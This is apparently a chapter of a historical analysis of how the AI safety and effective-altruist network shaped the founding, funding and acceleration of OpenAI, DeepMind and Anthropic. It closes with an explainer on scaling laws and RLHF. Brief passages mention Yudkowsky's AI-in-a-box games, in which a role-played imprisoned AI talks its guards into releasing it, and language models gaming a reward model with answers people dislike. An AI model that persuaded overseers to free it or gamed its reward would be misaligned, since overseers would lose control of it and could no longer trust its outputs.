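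Daniela Amodei's tie to effective altruism is her marriage to Karnofsky. She told an interviewer in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. Several effective altruists found this bizarre, given her husband's career. The marriage is better evidence that she had easy access to the movement's largest funder than of her own beliefs.

Published accounts of Anthropic's founding do not show that Brown, Clark, McCandlish or Olah belonged to the rationalist community or had family ties to it. They had worked with Amodei at OpenAI and shared his view that advanced AI could be very dangerous. That view is only a weak link to the rationalists, since Hinton also came to hold it and is not considered a rationalist.

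All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard. The promise is consistent with effective altruism, but many billionaires with no interest in the movement have made similar ones.

### Early staff and Karnofsky

Anthropic's board included a former head of Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser, a director until 2024, had run MIRI from 2011 to 2015 before he moved to Open Philanthropy. He was presumably the head of MIRI whom Landau-Taylor remembers questioning in 2013. Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy alongside Amodei, became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors.

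Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, was once married to MacAskill. She has said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization". The marriage is weak evidence of her own views or the company's, but it makes her very unlikely to have been wrong about who was an effective altruist. Her remark is therefore good evidence that some of her colleagues were.

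It is unknown how many of Anthropic's early staff came from the community. Hao writes that the growing AI safety community swelled Anthropic's ranks in 2021 and 2022, when members of the community's online forums urged one another to work at the major laboratories. The charity 80,000 Hours also recommended jobs there. Neither gives a count. The critic Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, divides the company's newly rich employees into avowed effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" and the merely curious. The second category is a problem because if denying that one is an effective altruist can count as a sign of being one, almost anyone at the company might belong to it.

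Karnofsky, who arrived last, had left OpenAI's board in 2021. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, when his wife was its president and his brother-in-law its chief executive. Amazon had been investing for more than a year by then, so his hiring cannot have helped Anthropic get started, but it shows how small this circle remained.

| Person | Role at Anthropic | Documented tie | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|---|
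| Dario Amodei | Co-founder, chief executive | Giving pledge, GiveWell post, advice to Open Philanthropy | Membership, friendship |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder, president | Wife of Karnofsky | Marriage |
| Kaplan | Co-founder | Student friend of Dario Amodei | Friendship |
| Brown, Clark, McCandlish, Olah | Co-founders | None beyond their work with Amodei | Agreement about risk |
| Askell | Early employee | Former wife of MacAskill | Former marriage |
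| Muehlhauser | Director until 2024 | Head of MIRI, then Open Philanthropy staff | Membership |
| Christiano | Trustee | Adviser to Open Philanthropy | Professional |
| Karnofsky | Employee from 2025 | Co-founder of GiveWell, head of Open Philanthropy | Leadership, marriage |

Only Muehlhauser was clearly a rationalist in the narrow sense, and he was a director, not a founder. The chief executive, the president's husband and an uncertain number of the staff were rationalists in the wide sense, in that they belonged to the network.

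### The first two rounds

Anthropic needed investors because it needed computing power from the start. In May 2021 it announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn (Anthropic, 2021). The other named investors were Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, James McClave and Eric Schmidt. The research centre was a foundation close to effective altruism, while Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came from outside the network. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor contributed, but a lead investor usually provides a large share. The round was nearly as large as all the donations OpenAI received in its first five years.

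The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried's FTX. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the research centre. Hao recounts that Bankman-Fried had wanted to be an academic until MacAskill persuaded him over lunch that he would do more good by getting rich and giving the money away. The largest early investment in Anthropic therefore came from a fortune that one of effective altruism's founders had encouraged him to make.

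FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic to institutional investors in 2024, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The network thus lost its largest holding within two years, though Anthropic kept the money FTX had invested.

| Date | Amount | Main investors | From the AI safety network |
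|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn | Tallinn, Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| April 2022 | $580 million | FTX (about $500 million) | Bankman-Fried, Ellison, Singh, Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| From 2023 | About $8 billion | Amazon | None |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | None named |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Buyers in the public share sale | Unknown |

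Fortune (2026) puts Amazon's investment, made in several instalments, at around $8 billion, more than eleven times the first two rounds combined. Google had also invested by 2023. By the time of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the rationalist blogger Mowshowitz (2026). The 2021 and 2022 rounds made up half of one percent of that total. The share sale then added the $81.3 billion in the table, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

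The big investors bought little control. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. But most such partners hold non-voting shares. Under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus, the founders together have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. So the network's share of the money shrank to almost nothing while people with ties to it kept running the company.

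### What Tallinn and Moskovitz wanted

Tallinn has said he invested in AI companies so that their shareholders would include someone worried about AI, and to displace investors who were less worried. By 2023 he had doubts. He signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He also said that Anthropic deserved credit for caring more about safety than its rivals, but that he was not sure it or anyone else should be handling something so dangerous.

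If another investor was ready to lead the 2021 round, Tallinn's money changed who owned Anthropic but hardly affected when it started. If nobody else was ready, he displaced no one, and his money let the company start sooner. He can't have fully displaced another investor and also made a large difference to the timing, so his defenders and critics have to make opposite assumptions about whether another investor was ready.

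Moskovitz gave a simpler reason, saying in a statement to The New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested "to promote safety". *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduced the statement. He had donated to OpenAI and fallen out with its leaders as it became more of a business. As a board observer at Anthropic, he could attend meetings but not vote, and the role apparently gave him little influence over the company's pace. By November 2026, with his stake worth billions, he was posting on social media that Anthropic, and AI in general, was advancing too fast for society to control.

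### The case for a safety-minded laboratory at the frontier

Like Altman in 2015, the founders believe that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever they do, but that belief doesn't settle when it will be built. They also give two reasons for being at the frontier.

One argument is that large models have abilities and faults that small ones lack, so researchers who want to make the most powerful systems safe have to work on models of about that size. In its first funding announcement, Anthropic promised "computationally-intensive research" into large systems that people could steer and understand. In March 2023 it said that its capabilities work produced the models its safety researchers used, and that it generally did not publish this work because it did not want to speed up progress. On this reasoning, the company could build a strong model, learn from it and keep the methods private,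 as it did for a while with Claude, its assistant.

The other reason is influence. Amodei argues that if a leading company binds itself to safety rules and still wins customers, its rivals will feel pressure to copy the rules, and governments may eventually turn them into law. He calls this a "race to the top". In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months, which is some evidence for the theory, although voluntary rules are easy to copy and rewrite.

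Both reasons hold only if Anthropic keeps up with the leading companies. Its researchers would learn less about the dangers that matter from a model two years behind the best, and OpenAI would have no need to imitate a company that had stopped competing with it. Staying close gives Anthropic influence, but it also gives rivals a reason to hurry. Hao sums up Amodei's position as "accelerating AI development while throttling AI adoption". This is at least consistent, since a company can build quickly and release slowly, but it works only if rivals don't react to models the company has not yet released.

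Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's recent prospectus as saying that the company will not slow the frontier on its own and wants most measures to slow it to apply to the whole industry. In his reading, its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, which Anthropic expects it must achieve or lose to its rivals. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of AI seriously, thinks the company played down both that danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound normal to investors. Even so, after five years the founders hold a majority of the votes and still describe themselves as unable to slow down alone.

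### Ellen's objection

Remmelt Ellen, whose question about the donors' role prompted Greenblatt's estimate, argued in 2025 that Anthropic's leading researchers had been "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. He acknowledges that his analysis is not balanced. Much of it covers what Amodei's group did at OpenAI, especially their work on scaling up language models. The rest is about Anthropic, which he thinks won the safety community's trust, staff and money and then competed on capabilities like other AI companies.

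Ellen's main evidence is a pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023. In it, Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the best then available and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months. Ellen says he and his friends in AI safety had not expected this and learned of it from a journalist. Later that year, Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In 2024, Anthropic released a model that many programmers preferred, and then the first widely available model that could operate a computer's browser by itself, though it worked badly.

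Ellen concedes that none of this went far beyond what other companies had, and that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI. These concessions suggest that until 2024 Anthropic mostly kept pace with the frontier. A company that keeps pace can speed up AI only by pushing other companies to move faster or by attracting resources. Anthropic may well have done both, but a list of product features isn't evidence that it did.

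He is more persuasive about the pattern across the three laboratories, in which worried people fund and staff a company, come to distrust its leaders, and then support a new company that promises to do better. People founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Each time, the older company kept operating, so the number of competitors grew. If the movement had cared less about who controlled AI, it would probably have had fewer reasons to start new laboratories.

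### What the founders might have done instead

The founders could have stayed at OpenAI, but not happily. According to Hao, people close to the Amodeis heard them call Altman's tactics "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". If they had stayed, OpenAI would have kept the leaders of its most successful project and might have reached its next models sooner. But OpenAI still released ChatGPT less than two years after they left, so their departure can't have delayed OpenAI by much.

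Google would have slowed Anthropic's founders down if they had gone there from OpenAI. Hao reports that after GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. If Dean couldn't get that computing power, a few recruits from OpenAI would hardly have got it in 2021.

The remaining alternative was ordinary venture capital. In September 2021, Index Ventures led a $40 million round for Cohere, a language-model company that former Google researchers had started. Anthropic's founders had a stronger record, having just built the best-known language model in the world, so they could probably have raised a similar amount within months. Raising $124 million would have been harder, and raising $500 million in the spring of 2022 harder still. Hao concludes that before ChatGPT, even Silicon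 Valley did not put unlimited money into scaling. After its release, investors were eager, and Anthropic quickly found money outside the network.

So without Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would probably have started when it did, but as a smaller company, and been about a year behind where it actually was in 2023. This is a guess. FTX's money may have mattered less to the first Claude than to later models, because Anthropic trained the first one in the spring of 2022, around when it announced the funding round. But Augment dates FTX's investment to 2021, so some of the money may have arrived early enough to pay for that training.

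A year's delay to Anthropic would have delayed the frontier very little at the time, because OpenAI was ahead and did not need Anthropic's models to make its own. If the frontier would have slipped by a tenth as much, the early backers' money brought the most capable models forward by about five weeks. Without the whole network, and not just its money, Amodei might never have come to regard Altman as a danger to humanity, and would then have had much less reason to leave OpenAI.

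### A third competitor

Anthropic's founding in 2021 mostly divided existing talent, as OpenAI's had in 2015. The few people who knew how to train very large models were now split between two companies and could no longer share results across them. Such a split can temporarily slow a field, because both companies have to solve the same problems.

The division did not last, because money and new recruits came in. OpenAI got most of its computing from Microsoft, and Amazon had no comparable partner until it invested in Anthropic. Without Anthropic, Amazon might have put some of that $8 billion into its own models, but the money seems unlikely to have gone to OpenAI. Anthropic therefore gave a second cloud company a way to fund frontier research, and probably increased total spending on it.

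Hao has reported that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic helped push OpenAI's leaders to release ChatGPT in November 2022, when they had been planning to wait for a stronger model. If so, Anthropic accelerated a competitor's release before releasing anything itself. The rumours would have changed only the release date, since the underlying model already existed. But the release had a larger effect afterwards, when ChatGPT's success set off spending across the industry. Releasing it a few months later would have delayed that spending too.

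By 2026 Anthropic was no longer OpenAI's smaller rival. Its annualised revenue rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion in January 2026, and it told investors to expect over $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. In May a funding round valued it at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Although a valuation reflects what investors expect to earn rather than what the models can do, it was no longer accurate to describe Anthropic as merely following other laboratories.

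Anthropic's absence would therefore set the frontier back more in 2026 than in 2023. The direct effect would still be small, because rivals were close behind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, only months after overtaking it in value. When the lead can change that fast, removing one company's models delays the frontier by a few months at most, provided the others would have worked just as hard without it.

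That proviso is doubtful, since Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power had reached roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count. In the short run, Anthropic's purchases leave fewer chips for its rivals, dividing the supply as the 2021 split divided the talent. Over several years, the orders encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which benefits every company's models. Anthropic may have made the models of 2026 arrive anywhere from a month or two to a year earlier, depending mostly on whether OpenAI and Google would have spent as much if they had been competing only with each other.

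## What laboratory leaders have said about AI risk writers

Altman has given Yudkowsky more credit for speeding up AI than any other laboratory leader has given a risk writer. On 3 February 2023, he posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" (far beyond respectable opinion), and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post in full.

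Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" for this. Altman also wrote that he thought an early but gradual arrival of AGI was probably the safest kind, which would make bringing it forward good for the world. Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone, so on his view the same praise amounts to an accusation. A Bloomberg newsletter, which digitalwalaindia's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) copies, raised the possibility that Altman was trolling him. Yudkowsky said he could not know, and Altman declined to comment. In 2025 Yudkowsky told the New York Times reporter whose profile DT Next reprinted that OpenAI's management was "noticeably worse than the pack".

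In December 2022 Yudkowsky told Altman that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. So any influence Yudkowsky had on the founding of OpenAI in 2015 must have come through his writing or through people who had read it.

| Altman's claim | Verdict | Evidence from the founding records |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI | Partly supported | Legg dates his serious interest in superintelligence to Yudkowsky's talk, but he already worked at an AGI company |
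| He helped DeepMind get funded | Supported | He introduced the founders to Thiel, whose side provided most of the first round |
| AGI was far outside the mainstream | Supported | Researchers and most investors dismissed it in 2010 |
| He was critical in the decision to start OpenAI | Partly supported | His ideas reached Altman and Musk, mostly through other people, alongside several other motives |
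| He did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI | Unsupported | Nothing in the record allows such a ranking |

Altman's reasons all concern attention, money and the decision to start a company. To rank Yudkowsky first, he would also have to compare him with the people who built the technology, such as Hinton's group in Toronto, the inventors of the transformer at Google, and Sutskever, as well as with himself. Altman left himself out of the post, which was modest but also convenient, since Yudkowsky had been accusing companies like his of endangering everyone.

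### What Altman wrote before OpenAI

Altman's earlier writing is a better guide to what influenced him. In a short blog post from February 2014, *AI*, he wrote that AI "likely won't work", as one could say of any new technology, but that AGI might, and if it did it would be "the biggest development in technology ever". He cited Andrew Ng, who had worked on Google's AI, for the idea that the brain learns everything with a single algorithm, which programmers might be able to find. He also quoted Nick Sivo on how hard it is to understand a brain by studying its neurons. He did not name Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any other risk writer, and he did not warn of extinction. He came closest to a warning when he wondered whether people would want to build conscious machines at all.

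Altman also mentioned private "or recently acquired" companies that were making impressive progress towards AGI in secret. He named none of them, but Google had bought DeepMind a few weeks earlier. If he meant DeepMind, Yudkowsky had already influenced Altman's view of the field, perhaps without Altman knowing it, by introducing the company's founders to Thiel.

Altman was interested in AGI a year before he wrote about its dangers, and at the time he credited a machine-learning researcher. He had also spent time in Stanford's AI laboratory as a student. The claim that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" therefore looks doubtful in Altman's own case, though he may have come across Yudkowsky years before and not mentioned it in a short blog post.

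By February 2015 he was frightened of superhuman machine intelligence, which he called "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He argued that such a machine would not need to hate people to threaten them. It might simply have other goals, and most goals can make use of resources that people need. He compared this to washing one's hands, which kills bacteria without any ill will towards them. He called Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had come out in the meantime, "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

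In the second part, reprinted with the first in the forum post *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, Altman called on governments to regulate, watch for groups close to building such a machine, and fund safety research. He suggested that, beyond a certain point, governments could require developers to work only on computers cut off from every network. He was not optimistic about such safeguards because he thought people would always be the weak link. He referred readers to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments" without naming Yudkowsky, who originated them. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in text conversations and persuaded some of the people guarding it to let it out.

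Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei. Two of the others were Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Muehlhauser therefore read, and presumably commented on, Altman's case for fearing AI a few months before Altman proposed a laboratory to Musk. This supports the narrow reading of "rationalist" better than the 2023 post does. In early 2015 Altman had no AI company to defend and no quarrel with Yudkowsky, so he had little reason to distort the truth. But the acknowledgment does not show what Muehlhauser changed, if anything. The other four readers, including Patrick Collison of Stripe, came from start-ups.

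The posts also help explain how a warning could turn into a plan to build. Altman wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because he thought a great deal would depend on the first superhuman machine. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both argued that the first one might control everything that came after it. A reader who accepts this and counts himself among the good guys has a strong reason to build it first. Altman still thought the machine was probably decades away, so he could have waited, but by the end of May he was asking Musk about a Manhattan Project for AI.

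Altman's critics still cite the post. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes his line about the greatest threat in reply to a call to "de-escalate the rhetoric" around AI, and asks why anyone should expect the public to stay calm if that line might be true.

### How close the decision was

Altman's more recent accounts of 2015 emphasize the nerve and ambition behind starting OpenAI. Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, asked him which early decisions had mattered most. "We got very close to not starting OpenAI", he answered, according to Barchart. He said that AGI had seemed a pipe dream, DeepMind had looked impossibly far ahead, and he had a good job helping start-ups that would actually work. He described the decision as "kind of coin flippy" throughout 2015. In The Singju Post's transcript of the conversation, he says that 99% of the world thought the founders were crazy,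 while the idea really resonated with the other 1%.

Other accounts of that year centre on dinners. Fortune (2023) describes one at the Rosewood Sand Hill hotel, where Altman, Musk and others discussed a transparent, open-source laboratory that would spread the benefits of AI widely. Google's purchase of DeepMind was the background to the conversation. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Altman says the dinner was explicitly about AI but thinks people have made too much of it, since there were many such dinners that summer, including many with Musk.

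If the decision was close to a coin flip, it is easier to believe that Yudkowsky was critical to it, but the same is true of other people and motives. Musk's money, Sutskever's willingness to leave Google and the fear of DeepMind could each have made the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had a 50% chance of starting with Yudkowsky's influence and a 30% chance without it. If his influence never put anybody off, it made the difference in (50 − 30) ÷ 50, or 40%, of the cases in which OpenAI started. Altman knows what was on his mind in 2015, but he cannot observe how likely OpenAI was to start without Yudkowsky, so asking him again or more carefully would not help.

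He also seems to misremember when some events happened. According to Fortune (2025), he told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort. But in February 2014 he was writing that AI probably wouldn't work, and his proposal to Musk dates from May 2015. He may have been bolder in private than on his blog, or he may be remembering 2015 as 2014. A one-year error matters here because the estimates of acceleration are themselves only a year or two.

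Altman's description of how lonely the field was also makes OpenAI's founders look brave, but here other people confirm it. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, reported that many prominent researchers found his basic views implausible or distracting, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot through opening a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex".

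The press has given his post more weight than one man's recollection deserves. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* and the New York Times profile both repeat that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision". Readers who see the phrase in several places could easily mistake it for a well-established finding, but every instance comes from the same post. The Spectator also calls Yudkowsky a key thinker behind the founders of effective altruism, which is hard to reconcile with that movement's beginnings in moral philosophy and global poverty.

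### Musk and Bostrom's book

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". But his fear of AI predated the book, since it was one of his reasons for investing in DeepMind. Bostrom probably strengthened that fear and gave Musk better arguments for it. The Bloomberg newsletter says that Yudkowsky helped convince Musk to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't explain how or when.

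When explaining why OpenAI was founded, Musk has talked about things other than AI risk writers. At the launch in 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked him and Altman how the laboratory had come about. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes Musk's answer, which was that as a matter of philosophy he wanted AI to be widespread. Testifying in 2026, he cited Larry Page. Each answer suited its occasion, since OpenAI was recruiting researchers who favored openness in 2015 and Musk was suing it over its charitable purpose in 2026.

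Founders' stories also leave out people who read the same book and did not start AI laboratories. Bill Gates recommended *Superintelligence* too, and in a talk in China quoted by The New Yorker, he said of people who saw no problem with AI, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Collison read Altman's drafts and kept running Stripe. Evidently, a convincing argument that AI is dangerous was not enough to make a rich technologist build it. Altman and Musk must have had some other motive, such as ambition or a particular dislike of Google, and either could have led them into AI anyway.

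### DeepMind's founders

Hassabis does not seem to credit the risk writers. In a post copied by SuperX, which tracks Twitter accounts, he calls AGI "the original and enduring goal" behind the founding of DeepMind and says he has always thought of AI as the ultimate tool for science. The influences he has named elsewhere, such as Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, are unconnected to the Singularity Institute. Yet he owed his meeting with Thiel to Yudkowsky, and in 2016 he thought well enough of Scott Alexander's essay to send it to Musk.

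Hassabis's silence about the AI risk writers probably reflects how he sees himself more than how DeepMind was funded. He wanted to build AGI before he met any of them, so he can honestly leave them out when he explains his motives, but he would have to include them in an account of how he paid for the company. Altman, by contrast, credited Yudkowsky with DeepMind's funding, although Altman had no part in it.

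Legg has credited his forecast to Kurzweil and, according to Hagey, his serious interest in superintelligence to Yudkowsky. Either answer alone would give the wrong impression of Yudkowsky's importance.

### Amodei's distance

Amodei has stronger documented ties to the AI safety network than any other head of a leading laboratory, and he is the most careful to distance himself from its gloomier members. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he gets very angry when people call him a doomer. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* warns readers against "doomerism", by which he means both a belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. He takes seriously several of the dangers Yudkowsky described, but he does not accept that they follow almost automatically from building a powerful AI.

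Amodei bases his belief that such an AI is close on measurements. Lockwood's collection of quotations from the essay includes one about a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do, beneath the changes in public mood. Amodei thinks AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. By 2026 he could point to years of results from his own companies, so he didn't need Kurzweil or Yudkowsky to make the case. We can't tell from this whether he needed them in 2007, when there were no such results and he was telling a friend about the Singularity.

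Amodei also had a commercial reason to keep his distance, because Anthropic was selling to large businesses and preparing to list its shares. The effective altruists who found his sister's similar disavowal bizarre had a point, since a person can drop a label and keep the beliefs and friends that came with it. His giving pledge, his advice to Open Philanthropy and his help with Altman's drafts are better evidence of his views in those years than what he says about doomers now.

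### Thiel's warning

Thiel, who had funded Yudkowsky's institute, thinks Yudkowsky had a large effect on OpenAI but describes it as interference. At a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Thiel warned Altman about the influence of effective altruists inside the company, telling him, "You don't understand how Eliezer has programmed half the people in your company." The Decoder takes the quotation from a Wall Street Journal report on Hagey's biography.

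Thiel's "half" was surely an exaggeration, and he had no obvious way of counting the employees he had in mind. After Altman was dismissed, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back, which is not what one would expect from a staff strongly influenced by Yudkowsky. But some signers, including Sutskever, were worried about AI, so the letter does not show that Thiel was wrong about what employees believed.

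Thiel went much further in a lecture on 15 September 2025, which Gizmodo reported from recordings. He said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", "someone like Greta [Thunberg] or Eliezer [Yudkowsky]". Thiel had complained as early as 2009 that the Singularity might take too long, so he was likely to see anyone who urged caution as an obstacle, and he may well have overestimated how much they slowed progress.

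Altman and Thiel could both be right, because they were talking about different years. Yudkowsky's ideas may have helped start OpenAI in 2015 and then made some of its employees more cautious by 2023. Thiel also assumed that employees who believed Yudkowsky would hold the company back, but several of the people at OpenAI who worried most about AI had spent the years in between improving its models.

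## What safety researchers contributed to more capable models

Safety researchers helped OpenAI make its language models larger, and then helped train them to do what users ask. Amodei led much of the scaling, and Christiano started the work on training models with people's ratings. Larger models can do more, while training on ratings mostly makes it easier to use the abilities a model already has, though that may be worth just as much to a company that sells products. Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010, so his work arguably counts as the rationalists' even on the narrow reading, while Amodei's counts only on the wide one.

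### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers split a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Raising that probability from 25% to 50% lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the loss.

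Scaling means doing this with more parameters, more text and more computing power. OpenAI's scaling laws paper of 2020 reported that the loss falls along a smooth curve as each of these grows. For a model with N parameters, and enough text and computing power to make use of them, the curve is roughly:

> Loss = (constant ÷ N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the formula gives a loss about 30% lower for an increase of that size. A laboratory could therefore estimate, before spending the money, how much better a bigger model would predict text, though it could not tell which new abilities the model would gain.

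A model trained only in this way continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as if completing a questionnaire. OpenAI addressed this in three steps.

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model produces several answers to each request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings. If one answer scores a point more than another, the reward model expects people to prefer it about 73% of the time.
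3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model only approximates people's taste. If training pushes too hard for high scores, the language model finds answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was after the first step:

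> Training target = score − β × distance from the earlier model

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. RLHF itself consists of the rankings and the reinforcement learning, and much of the argument about its importance depends on how far a company could have got with imitation alone.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-1, released in 2018, was mainly the work of Sutskever and Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher without known ties to the safety network. Amodei became interested because his safety team wanted to train a language model on human feedback, and GPT-1 was too weak for that. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Radford collected a larger and more varied set of texts, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models on those texts.

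The results also brought in money. Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI. He had not been impressed by OpenAI's game-playing program or its robotic hand. According to Hao, a few researchers flew to Seattle in April 2019 to show him an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarise documents and more or less answer questions about them. He dropped his opposition, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

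For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in the supercomputer Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when doctoral students at top universities thought ten chips a luxury. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, which would give it time to work on safety before anyone caught up. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed him mainly for other reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted the biggest gamble available.

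Safety researchers disagreed about scaling. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that, as he understands it, Irving supported scaling inside the company and Christiano opposed it. Mallaby's biography of Hassabis lists Christiano among the advocates of "aggressive scaling", but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Christiano has some reason to distance himself from scaling, since he thinks the main argument against the safety researchers' influence concerns their part in training language models rather than RLHF.

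With Sutskever, Brockman and Altman in favour, OpenAI would probably have built something like GPT-3 without Amodei, though perhaps smaller or later. It is harder to say whether another company would have done so. Hao concludes that the race to build giant models could only have started at OpenAI. Ngo thinks she ignores the falling price of computing. If the price halves every two and a half years, a laboratory willing to spend only a quarter as much as OpenAI could afford the same training run five years later. So Ngo is right that somebody would have built such a model, but a cautious laboratory could have taken a long time to do it.

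### The scaling laws paper

Four of Anthropic's seven founders, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, co-wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". Its scaling curves made GPT-3 look like a calculated expense inside OpenAI. According to Richard Ngo, the paper also did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

Ngo initially cited the paper in his post as proof that Amodei would not hold back even work that so directly sped up AI. He retracted this after two replies. One pointed out that OpenAI had delayed publishing the paper for about six months, and the other reported hearing from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his leadership of the team, but he still suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei.

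The retraction matters for judging Amodei, but not much for timing. Publication gave rivals the same information regardless of who wanted to publish, and the six-month delay gave OpenAI a head start. Others could probably have made the discovery, because researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported similar curves in 2017.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

RLHF in its modern form began with a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike, Brown, Legg, Amodei and a colleague, which described training a simulated figure to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and the program learned what to aim for from their choices. The method also worked for Atari games and simulated walking, with people judging less than 1% of what the program did. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most machine-learning researchers he had spoken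 to before the paper thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He had considered using artificial feedback for the experiment, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real people.

Christiano meant RLHF as a first step, because people cannot reliably rate answers they don't understand. He hoped to move on to iterated amplification, in which a person and several AI assistants break a hard question into easier ones. Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, preferred debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Both methods require a model that can already learn from human judgments.

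A first attempt to apply RLHF to language, in mid-2017, used an older kind of network and did not look promising. Irving then built a larger team, which got RLHF working on language models in 2019. After Irving left, Christiano took over what Filan (2021) calls OpenAI's language model alignment team. In 2020 the team used RLHF to train models to write summaries, and the results looked good enough for products.

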